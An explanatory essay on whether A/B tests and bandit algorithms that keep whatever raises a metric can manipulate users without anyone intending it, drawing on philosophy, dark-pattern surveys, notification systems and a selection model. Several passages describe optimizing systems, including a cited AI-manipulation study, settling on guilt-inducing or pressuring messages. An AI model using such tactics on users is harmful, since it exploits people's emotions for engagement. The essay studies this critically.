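# A/B Testing, Optimization and Manipulation Without Intent

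## What is the problem with an algorithm that picks whatever changes behaviour?

A/B testing is a way of choosing between versions of a website, app or message by experiment. The company or other body that runs the platform (the operator) picks a behaviour it wants more of, such as clicks, purchases or return visits. The measurement of that behaviour is called the target metric. The operator then shows different versions, called variants, to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. The variant that does best on the target metric usually stays. Software can run most of this process with little supervision, and no step requires anyone to ask why that variant did best.

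The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses an algorithm that tests different content, interfaces and notifications on a platform and keeps those that increase a targeted behaviour, such as voting for a candidate, buying a product or just continuing to use the platform. The algorithm could plausibly settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them deliberately. But it has no intent, and its designers may have neither wanted nor foreseen the result. This raises the question of whether the algorithm still manipulates its users.

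A shop's website offers a discount in exchange for an email address, and software tests several labels for the button that declines the offer. A plain "No thanks" does badly. "No thanks, I hate saving money" brings in the most addresses, so the software keeps it. This test is invented, but *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) found the label in a survey of shopping websites. If a marketing manager had picked it because it makes people feel silly about refusing, most of us would call the choice manipulative, if only in a petty way. In the invented test, nobody picked it for that reason, and the software selected it only by comparing how many addresses each label brought in.

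Someone wrote the label, and if that copywriter meant to shame customers, this would be ordinary manipulation. The puzzle arises only when the variant has an innocent origin, such as a joke, a careless sentence or a line that a program generated. *Deceptive Patterns* (Brignull, 2023) describes a subscription offer that fails to explain its ongoing charges only because the writer didn't take enough care. Revenue surges, the business comes to rely on the money, and its managers may not understand where it comes from. Brignull calls such cases "profitable accidents".

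The difficulty remains even when the operator means well. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a 2024 Cardiff University post by the philosophers who wrote the paper *Manipulative Machines*, describes an invented case in which an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks on advertisements. After some training, it does something the engineer did not foresee: it shows all sorts of American users extreme-right propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because sympathisers enjoy the videos and everyone else finds them repulsive but can't look away.

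Stated exactly, the puzzle is that three claims all look right and cannot all be true:

1. The influence that the algorithm settled on is manipulation.
2. An influence is manipulation only if someone had a manipulative intention.
3. Nobody had one.

The user's experience supports the first claim, because the user reads the same words, feels the same twinge and makes the same click whoever or whatever chose the label. The second fits the way people normally use the word "manipulation", which is to accuse somebody of something. The third needs a little care, because the operator did intend to get more email addresses. But it did not intend any particular way of getting them, including the shaming.

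### Between persuasion and coercion

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Philosophers usually begin by contrasting it with rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and coercion, which applies incentives so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in an early discussion from medical ethics, considered a doctor who wants a patient to take a drug. The doctor could argue for the drug or force it on the patient. The three considered it manipulation if the doctor instead let it be known that a refusal would be upsetting, so that an intimidated patient gave in without being convinced.

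Not every influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is manipulation, though. People dress up for job interviews, and health campaigns use graphic pictures of what smoking does, and neither is obviously manipulative. A definition of manipulation has to distinguish it from these other influences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most attempts at a definition into three rough families.

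Some define manipulation as influence that **bypasses or undermines reason**. Taken literally, this is far too narrow, because hardly anything bypasses a person's reasoning altogether except subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a more usable version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. For example, a flower shop's website might select the largest bouquet in advance. Shoppers then compare the other bouquets with this expensive one and are more likely to overlook the cheapest. Mathur and colleagues class this tactic as at least partly covert. But the definition leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss and which people also call manipulation.

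Other philosophers treat manipulation as **trickery**, in which the manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind. This may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention to the wrong thing. A countdown timer on an offer that isn't going to end is an obvious example in an interface. Mathur and colleagues checked 393 timers by having software revisit the sites every four hours for five days. They counted a timer as deceptive if it reset with the same offer still running, or if it ran out and the offer continued, and found 157 that did one or the other. Trickery accounts have trouble with tactics like nagging and charm offensives, which don't have to put anyone in a faulty state of mind.

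Another account treats manipulation as **pressure** that penalizes refusal, but not severely enough to count as coercion. The "I hate saving money" button fits this account because it hides nothing and makes refusal slightly embarrassing. Designers call this confirmshaming, and the same survey found 169 instances. The fit isn't perfect, since a trickery theorist could say that the button works by inducing shame that the shopper has no reason to feel. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Some define manipulation as trickery or pressure, while Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have each argued that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can capture the concept.

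Definitions of all three kinds often refer to intent, which matters when an algorithm does the choosing. Jason Hanna, writing about damage to deliberation, specifies the "intentional use of nonrational means". Robert Noggle's 1996 trickery account defines manipulation as an "attempt" to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, writing about pressure, refer to the influencer's "primary intent". Read strictly, these definitions exclude the bouquet, the timer and the button if a test put them there and nobody had any such intent. Anne Barnhill's definition doesn't mention intent. It refers to directly influencing someone so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, typically against her own interest, and on its face it could cover much of what a test selects.

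### Nudges and dark patterns

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term *nudge* for a deliberate but subtle and non-coercive influence that aims to get people to make better choices. A cafeteria manager nudges by putting the healthy food at eye level. A surgeon nudges by telling a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, which makes the patient more likely to agree to it. Sunstein and Thaler call bad nudges *sludge*. UChicago News gives the example of a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them phone during limited hours to cancel.

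People still dispute whether nudges manipulate, and one exchange in that dispute bears directly on testing. Defenders point out that some influence is unavoidable, since something has to be at eye level and the surgeon has to put one of the numbers first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He plainly isn't excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

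The defence also applies to interfaces, since every form has some default and every button needs a label. The reply is harder to apply, because it depends on the man having shoved his rival on purpose. Unlike an accidental bump, a variant that survived a test is there because of what it does to people, but perhaps nobody deliberately aimed it at them.

A *dark pattern* is an interface design that leads users to choices they did not mean to make, or would not make if well informed. Mathur and colleagues add that the design benefits the online service. The bouquet, the timer and the button are all examples. Mathur and colleagues found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of roughly 11,000 shopping websites, or about 11% of the sites. Their software read only text, so the true figure must be higher. Since this sort of survey records only what is on the page, it can't show how many of the 1,818 somebody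 designed for the purpose and how many a test happened to keep.

Even so, people usually describe dark patterns as deliberate, because the term was originally defined that way. Brignull, who coined it in 2010, defined a dark pattern as an interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things". Designers already had a word for common mistakes, the antipattern, and he wanted one for practices that harm users and benefit the business. Purpose was therefore part of what separated a dark pattern from bad design. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Representative Lisa Blunt Rochester still defined dark patterns this way, telling the heads of Google, Twitter and Facebook that they were "intentionally deceptive user interfaces that trick people".

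Researchers are less united than that suggests. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions from scholarship, legislation and regulators' reports. Eight of them mention the designer's intent, and another eight don't address the designer's role at all. (The remaining three refer to designers who abuse their knowledge of human behaviour, without mentioning intent.)

Claims about designers' intent also rest on thin evidence. In *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, published in April 2026, Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää re-examined four of the most cited articles in the field and found that writers often assert intent, or the lack of it, as fact. One workshop description presented dark patterns as "intentionally created by designers" and cited three studies, none of which had examined designers' intentions. The few studies that did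 found that some designers gave way to managers and clients, some lacked skill or awareness, and some thought they were improving the product. Havinen and colleagues also think it quite possible for such a pattern to emerge from the way people use a system, without anyone intending it. This is a conjecture, and they offer no example, but the case they describe closely resembles the encyclopedia's algorithm.

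### Three questions that are easy to run together

To find out whether testing does produce influences of this kind, we have to look at how tests work and what they have selected. The encyclopedia claims only that it plausibly does.

Whether such influences are manipulation depends on how the word is defined. Test data cannot settle this, because two people can agree on every fact about the shop's button and still disagree about what "manipulation" means.

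Whether these practices are wrong is a separate question from whether they are manipulative, even though "manipulation" normally carries disapproval. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires intent will deny that a fake timer chosen by a test manipulates anybody, but the timer still misinforms shoppers about the offer, and they lose the same amount of money whether or not it counts as manipulation. In another case, the developers of an app for patients might test its reminders and find that patients take the most pills when the reminder makes them feel guilty. On a pressure account, using that reminder may well be manipulation, but it may also be justified.

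Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it. Cohen thinks it isn't even typically bad. Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right of the target's. If she is correct, we can settle much of what people want to know about the algorithm without deciding whether to call it a manipulator.

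### The answers on offer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible answers to whether an algorithm without intent can manipulate. One is that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the lack of intent doesn't rule out manipulation. Another is that manipulation does require intent, so the algorithm's influence isn't manipulation. The entry predicts that many people will find both answers unappealing. A compromise is to require intent for manipulation in the full sense but allow that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, or exert what Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influences. Michael Klenk would define manipulation by a lack of concern for how one's influence operates, so technologies manipulate in the full sense wherever that concern is missing. The last answer looks to the designer but requires less than intent, so an algorithm is manipulative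 when its designer did not take enough care to keep it from influencing people in manipulative ways.

The entry cites *Manipulative Machines* for the looser sense. In a post for Cardiff University, the same authors make the stronger claim that algorithms "really can manipulate people" and that this needn't be metaphor or imprecise talk. That puts them much closer to those who would drop the intent requirement altogether.

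## How does a platform choose an interface by testing?

Suppose a language-learning app sends its users a daily reminder, and its operator wants more of them to come back. The current reminder, A, only names the lesson due: "Your lesson on the past tense is ready." A copywriter proposes B, which is meant to make people feel guilty: "You said you'd practise yesterday. We waited." The operator can find out which works better by sending both and counting how many users return after each.

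The platform first chooses a target metric, in this case the share of users who open the app within a day of getting the reminder. Then it picks 100,000 users and splits them at random into two groups of 50,000. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta's software makes such a split, a method they consider broadly standard in the industry. The software gives each test a random number, attaches it to each user's ID, and runs the result through a hash function, which scrambles it into a new number that determines the user's group. Users therefore stay in the same group throughout a test but are reshuffled for the next one.

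Because the split is random, both groups should contain about the same share of keen learners, lapsed learners and people on holiday. If one group returns more often, the cause is either the reminder or chance. (This assumes that one user's reminder doesn't affect what other users do. The assumption often fails in markets for rides or holiday homes, as Legge (2025) points out in an article for Stanford's business school, because whatever one group of customers books is no longer available to the rest.)

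A day later, 5,000 of the users who got A have returned, or 10.0%, and 5,300 of those who got B, or 10.6%. A significance test measures how easily chance alone could produce a gap like that. Across both groups 10.3% of users returned. If this were the true rate for both reminders, the gap between two groups of 50,000 would have a standard error of

√(0.103 × 0.897 × (1/50,000 + 1/50,000)) ≈ 0.0019,

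or about 0.19 percentage points. The observed gap is 0.6 points. Dividing it by the standard error gives z ≈ 3.1. If the reminders were equally good, a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, would turn up in about two tests out of a thousand. The usual cut-off is five in a hundred, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, so B wins comfortably.

InfoQ reports that Spotify expects a test's outcome to support one of three actions: ship, abort or iterate. Here the operator ships B to everybody, perhaps after checking that a second measure, such as uninstalls, has not become worse. Such a measure is called a guardrail metric. B then becomes the baseline, and next week somebody proposes a new reminder, C, to test against it.

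As with the shop's button, the writer's purpose makes no difference to the result. If B had been a clumsy joke and the same 5,300 people had come back, z would still be 3.1. The test also doesn't measure whether those people are glad they came back.

### How many tests platforms run

Large platforms run these tests routinely. More than sixteen years after it set up its experimentation platform, Microsoft was running thousands of tests a month across most of its major products. Four products in one of its product groups each run hundreds of tests a day on millions of users, according to another Microsoft post. A user can be in many tests at once because the software assigns users to each test independently. Microsoft has rarely found that one test distorts the result of another.

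Burtch and colleagues studied a sample of 181,890 tests that advertisers ran on Meta's platforms, all started within about twelve weeks in the spring of 2025. That is more than 2,000 a day, not counting Meta's own tests. Other figures are less reliable. VWO's *How To Run 25,000 A/B Tests in 2026* credits Booking.com with 25,000 tests a year, but VWO sells testing software and has an interest in large numbers. In BBC Science Focus' *Facebook is still experimenting on you in really strange ways, research claims*, the researcher David Hardisty estimates that each Facebook user is in around ten experiments at a time, but Facebook did not confirm this.

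Most new variants don't win. Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments* quotes Ron Kohavi, who used to run experimentation at Microsoft's search engine Bing, as finding that only about a third of well-designed tests there improved their target metric. Some variants also win by chance. If an operator tests 1,000 variants that make no difference, about 25 will beat the existing version at the usual cut-off.

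### Bandit algorithms

In an A/B test, half the users get the worse version until the test ends. A bandit algorithm reduces that number by moving users towards whichever version is doing better while the results are still coming in. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a bag of tokens would try several machines, keep track of what each one pays, and gradually put more tokens into the ones that pay best.

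One common method is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson described in 1933. For each reminder, the software keeps a probability distribution over its unknown return rate. A Beta distribution is a convenient choice. Its first parameter is one plus the number of users who returned, and its second is one plus the number who didn't. Both reminders start with Beta(1, 1), which treats every return rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Each distribution narrows as results accumulate.

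Say that the app has sent each reminder to 1,000 users, and that 100 of them returned after A and 106 after B. A now has Beta(101, 901) and B has Beta(107, 895). When the next user is due a reminder, the software does the following:

1. It draws one return rate at random from each distribution, perhaps 9.7% for A and 11.2% for B.
2. It sends the reminder with the higher draw, which here is B.
3. It records what happens. If the user returns, B's distribution becomes Beta(108, 895), and if not, Beta(107, 896).

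The two distributions still overlap a lot, so A gets the higher draw about a third of the time and is shown to about a third of users. This is deliberate, because 2,000 results are too few to rule A out. With the full results of the A/B test (5,000 returns for A and 5,300 for B), A would get the higher draw only about once in a thousand times, so almost all users would see B without anyone having declared it the winner.

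Both methods look for the reminder that works best on average. A contextual bandit chooses one for each kind of user. Suppose half of the app's users are new and the other half have been learning for years, and that the overall figures hide a difference between them:

| Users | A: lesson due | B: guilt |
|---|---|---|
| New learners | 9.0% | 12.4% |
| Long-standing learners | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| Everyone | 10.0% | 10.6% |

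After an A/B test, the platform would show everyone B. A contextual bandit with enough data would show B to the new learners and A to the others, and 11.7% of users would return. The bandit would be selecting the users who respond to guilt, though nobody had programmed it to do so and its records contain nothing about guilt.

Real systems use many more features than this. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) use a contextual bandit called LinUCB to choose between push notifications. For each notification, a regression model predicts the user's response from what the software knows about that user. The software adds a bonus to the prediction when it has little data on how similar users respond to that notification, then sends the one with the highest total. So it keeps trying notifications it is uncertain about until it has enough data to judge them.

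The gains from this sort of personalization are easy to overrate. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation in which users' features had no effect on which message worked best. The contextual bandit still beat random sending by 11.6%, but only because it avoided the weaker messages, which a single fixed choice could also have done. In their live test of five push messages, the bandit produced no overall gain for the business. They attributed this mainly to the messages, which worked about equally well on the users who made most of the purchases.

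### Notification systems in use

Duolingo is a real counterpart to the invented app. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020), written by Duolingo engineers, describes how the company chooses its reminders, and Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* explains it more informally. Staff write new reminders, try each on a small number of learners, and add only the best to the permanent pool. Duolingo used to pick from the pool at random. Now a bandit algorithm picks by how likely each reminder is to get a learner to complete a lesson. Its designers began with the results of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

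An ordinary bandit is unsuitable for reminders for two reasons. First, some reminders are available only for some learners, such as those who have bet on keeping up their streak of daily practice. (An option that is sometimes unavailable is called "sleeping".) Many people with long streaks will do a lesson whatever the app sends them, so a reminder written for them looks more effective than it is. The engineers therefore compare each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. Second, an ordinary bandit finds the best option and repeats it, but learners respond less to a message they have just seen. Duolingo's algorithm lowers the score of a recently used reminder and lets the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve that the company uses for vocabulary.

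Duolingo reported that within weeks, more learners were completing lessons more often, and that the algorithm was especially good at bringing back new learners. The company jokes that people who swipe away its reminders have "probably felt a bit guilty in the process". This shows that a company can know about such a reaction and still measure only lessons, though it doesn't show that the algorithm favours guilt.

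More recent systems also decide when to interrupt people. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPS, which ByteDance runs on Douyin, a Chinese video app with over a billion users. STEPS controls the timing of notifications but does not write them. Each time it activates for a user, one model decides whether to send a notification now, and another decides how long to wait, up to 24 hours, before the system considers that user again. A lighter model screens out activations that are unlikely to be worth the computing time.

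Both main models work towards a total of the form

R = Σ (r⁺ − λr⁻),

where r⁺ is a reward when the user becomes active and r⁻ is a penalty when the user switches notifications off. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. ByteDance trained the system on values of λ between 0 and 1, so that staff can change the balance later without training it again. In an A/B test, STEPS raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.28% and cut the rate at which they disabled notifications by 1.9%. The first figure sounds tiny, but it amounts to 2.8 million extra active days for every billion.

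Kuaishou, a video app, tested a system that recommends videos and their creators in notifications. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that the click rate rose by 1.58%, daily users by 0.18% and time spent on the app by 0.15%. The click rate rose almost nine times as much as daily users, so a team that judged the system by clicks alone would think it far more successful than a team that judged it by daily users.

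### Why some advertising tests aren't fully randomized

In the reminder test, chance alone decided who saw what, but in tests that businesses run on advertising platforms such as Google's and Meta's, targeting often plays a part too. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) give the example of a landscaper who tests one ad that presents her native-plant gardens as beautiful and another that presents them as sustainable. The platform randomly decides which users are eligible for which ad. Most eligible users never see the ad, however, because the targeting algorithm shows it to the people it predicts will respond. The two ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, which is called divergent delivery. For example, the sustainability ad may go largely to people who comment on nature photos, and the beauty ad to people who post about crafts.

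It can even reverse the result. Suppose nature lovers click on the beauty ad 10% of the time and on the sustainability ad 9% of the time, while for everyone else the rates are 2% and 1.5%. The beauty ad is better with both groups. But if nature lovers make up 70% of those who see the sustainability ad and only 30% of those who see the beauty ad, the totals are 6.75% for sustainability and 4.4% for beauty. The landscaper sees only the totals, and rebuilds her marketing around the weaker message. (The click rates are invented, but Braun and Schwartz show mathematically that targeting can change both the size and the sign of a result.)

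The researchers ran into the problem while testing job advertisements for the City of Detroit in 2018. Over three weeks, Facebook's testing tool showed 14 ads to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer. The difference is modest, but gender was one of the few things the researchers could check. The algorithm uses far more information than the advertiser sees, so correcting for gender would not make the groups comparable.

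Burtch and colleagues could use Meta's internal data, since four of the five work for the company, one of them part-time. They compared the audiences of the ads within each A/B test on 86 characteristics, most of them from the numerical profile that Meta uses to rank ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In Meta's other kind of test, which compares people eligible for an ad with a group from whom the platform withholds it, only 0.16% of comparisons exceeded that threshold. The imbalance also disappeared in A/B tests that used nearly identical settings for both ads, including the goal of reaching as many people as possible. Only three tests in the main sample met the strictest conditions, though a search of two more years found 17 others.

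Meta designed its A/B tests to work this way, and Burtch and colleagues defend the design. An advertiser who will keep using the same targeting wants to know how each ad will perform with it, and the test measures this well. Braun and Schwartz agree that the harm depends on what the advertiser wants to learn. But an ad may win such a test because of who saw it, so its success is weak evidence that its wording has any special power over people. The test of the guilt reminder avoids this problem because the groups differed only in the message they got.

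### What people still decide

Software now does part of nearly every step, though how much varies from one company to another.

| Step | What people decide | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing variants | The wording and design, or a stock of parts | Combine the parts, or write whole messages |
| Setting the target metric | Which behaviour counts, and over what period | Learn how to weigh several behaviours |
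| Assigning users | Who is eligible, and how many take part | Split them at random, or let a bandit choose |
| Judging the result | How much evidence is enough | Calculate the result |
| Deploying the winner | Whether to ship, reject or revise it | Shift users to it without separate approval |

Of these decisions, the choice of metric has the widest effect. It is difficult because the behaviour a company cares about, such as a purchase, may come weeks after the message, too late for a bandit that has to learn every day. Teams therefore train the bandit on a signal that arrives sooner. Lee and colleagues found that one system had learned from a same-day signal that correlated with later purchases across users. Across the five messages, however, those that scored highest on the signal seemed to lead to the fewest purchases, and measuring over a longer period reversed the pattern. Five messages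 are too few to be sure. But people had to catch any error in the signal, because the bandit would have optimized for a wrong one just as efficiently.

People also set some limits by hand rather than having the software learn them. On Douyin, one engineer-written rule blocks new notifications for some minutes after the last one, and another does the same after a user opens the app unprompted. These rules prevent bursts of spam but don't affect the content of notifications.

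*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) reports a test of how long such a system can run without people, conducted on 8.8 million inactive users of a delivery app. All three researchers work for Aampe, which supplies the software. Marketers wrote components such as greetings, offers and tones of voice, and the software assembled them into messages and chose when and how to send them, using Thompson sampling. It handled 90% of the users, while the other 10% got the app's usual messages. For four months the marketers kept adding and adjusting components. Then they stopped, and the software ran without their input for seven months.

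The software's users had 65% more days on which they opened the app from a notification in the first period, and 57% more in the second. Days with an order or similar action rose by only 0.3% in the first period and 0.2% in the second, and the second increase was within the margin of error. The gains held steady for about four months after the marketers stopped and then began to shrink, so new human writing still seems to help. Some companies are automating the writing too. In the system that *PushGen* (2025) describes, text from a language model replaced the earlier wording in 85% of the notifications sent.

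Software can combine ten greetings, ten offers and ten closing lines into a thousand different messages. Marketers can write and approve all thirty parts without ever seeing the combination that the software sends most often.

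## Why might testing favour manipulative variants?

An A/B test records what users did but not why, so it counts all 300 extra people whom the guilt reminder brought back to the language app in the same way. Some may have been glad to be reminded of a lesson they had meant to do. Others may have misread "We waited" as a hint that they were about to lose their progress, or felt bad about ignoring the reminder.

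A variant can win by helping users or by manipulating them, and the operator sees the same number either way. If manipulation changes behaviour at all, keeping whichever variant changes behaviour most will tend to keep some manipulation.

### A model of the best of twenty

The strength of this tendency depends on how much the variants differ. A small model can illustrate this, though it doesn't describe any real platform. In the model, each variant changes the target metric by b + m, where b is the part that comes from informing or helping users and m is the part that comes from mistakes or pressure. Both are measured relative to the existing version, so a variant with a negative m manipulates users less than that version does. Across variants, b and m are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The operator tries n variants, measures b + m exactly for each, and keeps the variant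 with the highest total.

The total b + m has a standard deviation of √(var(b) + var(m)). The best of n variants therefore has an expected total of e(n) times that, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, m makes up a share var(m) / (var(b) + var(m)) of any given total, because whichever part varies more contributes more to the extremes. Multiplying the winner's total by this share gives

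expected m of the winner = e(n) × var(m) / √(var(b) + var(m)).

The same formula with var(b) on top gives the winner's expected b. With 20 variants, e(n) is about 1.87, and the results are as follows:

| Assumptions (20 variants) | Winner's expected b | Winner's expected m |
|---|---|---|
| b and m both have standard deviation 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Standard deviation of m raised to 2 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
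| Both 1, plus measurement noise of 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| b has 2, m has 1, correlation −0.8 | 3.34 | −0.84 |

When b and m vary equally, half of the winner's advantage comes from manipulation. A variant picked at random has a positive m half the time, but the best of 20 has a positive m about 95% of the time. The winner is also more helpful than average, because the test measures only the combined effect of help and manipulation.

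When m varies twice as much as b, manipulation makes up four-fifths of the winner's advantage. The winner is also less helpful than before, because some of the most helpful variants now lose to variants that mislead or pressure users more. Testing more variants increases both parts without changing their proportions. With 1,000 variants and equal spreads, e(n) is about 3.24 and the winner's b and m are each about 2.29.

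Real test results also include noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 as well, the winner's measured effect is about 3.23, but a third of that is chance and will vanish after launch. Experimenters call this the winner's curse. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes eight large replications of interface patterns that earlier tests had credited with big effects. All eight effects were substantially smaller than originally claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that many of the earlier tests were too small to have even a 50% chance of detecting the effect. Noise therefore weakens the selection argument, because some of the variants that operators keep barely help or manipulate anyone.

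The other assumptions can fail too. A message that presses people may help them less, for instance if a warning takes up space that useful information would have filled. The last row of the table shows that testing can then select against manipulation. With those spreads, this requires a correlation below −0.5, and with equal spreads no correlation short of −1 is enough. The mean of m also matters. If it is −2, because an operator's writers mostly produce gentler messages than the existing one, the winner's expected m in the first row falls to −0.68.

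### Goodhart's law

The model is a simple case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, wrote the law as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. This has the same form as the model above, with helping users as the goal and manipulation as the discrepancy. They found that the effect of stricter selection on the measure depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates shrinks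 towards zero, but extremely slowly, and stricter selection still raises G somewhat.

The result is much worse if the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common. For a goal with an upper limit, stricter selection at first improves the goal, then makes it worse, until it is back where it would have been with no selection. The two researchers suggest, as a rough rule for such cases, that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% may do harm. Keeping the best of 20 variants selects the top 5%, which is stricter than that.

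The b-plus-m model assumes normal distributions, so it may understate how much rare, large successes matter. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, examined tests at Bing and found that the quality of new ideas had extremely fat tails. The best variants will be nearly all m if those large successes come from manipulation, and nearly all b if they come from real improvements, such as a much faster page. We can't tell which from the effect on a metric, because the test measures only the sum of b and m.

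A metric can also fail because it predicts the goal without causing it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. A team might find that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and then try to raise activity on day seven, for example by sending a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven is a much poorer sign of long-term use when a notification prompts it than when people come back because they like the product.

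### What the argument needs

The selection argument is only as good as its conditions, and there are four of them.

A test can select a manipulative variant only if there is one among the candidates, but this condition is probably easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with a list of tactics that includes charming people, exaggerating the advantages of an option and making somebody feel guilty. These are ordinary ways of talking, so a few dozen one-line messages written to bring users back will usually include a mild version of at least one.

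The manipulation also has to raise the metric, and it may not, because people may ignore a guilt trip or resent it. The evidence that it does is suggestive. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that many platform employees at an earlier workshop had found negative correlations between the quality of content and how much users engage with it. The correlations didn't appear everywhere, but many of the employees said they were large. Low quality is not the same as manipulation, though clickbait is a fair example of both.

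For a test to favour a manipulative variant, the harm the variant does has to appear after the test ends or go unmeasured. Tests that decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues' participants said that on social media, a change to ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily users. Asking people how they feel is of limited help, because Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

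El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a simulation to show how badly an unmeasured harm can mislead. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, which was to benefit the user. The best algorithm for the user scored 56,539 on the goal. The one with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The setting is extremely simple, and they don't claim that the result is compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show that even when a measure correlates fairly well with the goal across all candidates, the candidate with the highest measured score can do very poorly on the goal.

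Finally, testing favours manipulative variants only if nothing filters them out. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends tracking opt-outs, muting, complaints and the risk of uninstalling, and treating limits on them as hard constraints that no gain in clicks can override. Guardrail metrics like these detect a variant only if it annoys people enough to act, so they'll miss one that makes a million people feel slightly guilty but doesn't lead them to change their settings.

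All four conditions can hold without leading to manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may have an incentive to influence people and still not act on it, perhaps because it had too little data or learned another way to score well. In their example of such an incentive, a recommender benefits from steering people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already put in so many hours.

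### One message for each weakness

When software picks a message for each user separately, as a contextual bandit tries to do, it can pick a message that isn't the best on average. Suppose that all 20 variants do equally well across the whole user base, but that each variant's b and m vary from user to user with a standard deviation of 1. Sending everybody the same variant gains nothing. Sending each user the variant that works best on them produces an average b and m of 1.32 each, the same as in the first row of the table. One user might get a message that induces guilt, another a warning about a lost streak, and another a hint that friends are ahead.

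This assumes perfect knowledge of every user, which no platform has, and the contextual bandit that Lee and colleagues tested produced no overall gain. But platforms do collect the relevant data. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* explains that Facebook predicts how likely a user is to open the app after a notification and how likely they are to want the notification. One signal for the second prediction is how many notifications of the same type the user has clicked, so a click made out of guilt counts as evidence that the user wants more of them.

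Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, use the term "Automated Influence" for AI that analyses people's data to target interventions at their behaviour. They argue that objections to it, including that it is manipulative, are stronger when aimed at the whole structure than at single interactions. This seems right for reminders, because one message that makes someone feel guilty is trivial, but a system that learns who responds to guilt and sends them such messages every evening matters more.

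### Don't manipulated users leave?

Platform operators can reasonably reply that users who feel tricked or harassed eventually leave, and that the metrics of a business that depends on them will then fall. In terms of the model, m may be positive over two weeks and negative over two years. An operator that measures for long enough will then drop the manipulative variants out of self-interest.

A Facebook experiment supports the reply. For more than a year, one group of users got only the notifications that Facebook judged relevant, while a control group's notifications were not filtered this way. At first the filtered group spent less time on Facebook, but after a year it was spending more time there than the control group. An operator that stopped the test at the initial drop would have concluded that more notifications were better.

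Meta's analysts published this experiment in 2022, under a title saying that sending only a few notifications raised both app usage and user satisfaction. Sigerson and colleagues summarize the result without giving the size of either change, and cite no replication. The experiment tested the relevance of notifications rather than their wording, so it shows that annoying users can backfire but not whether making them feel guilty does too.

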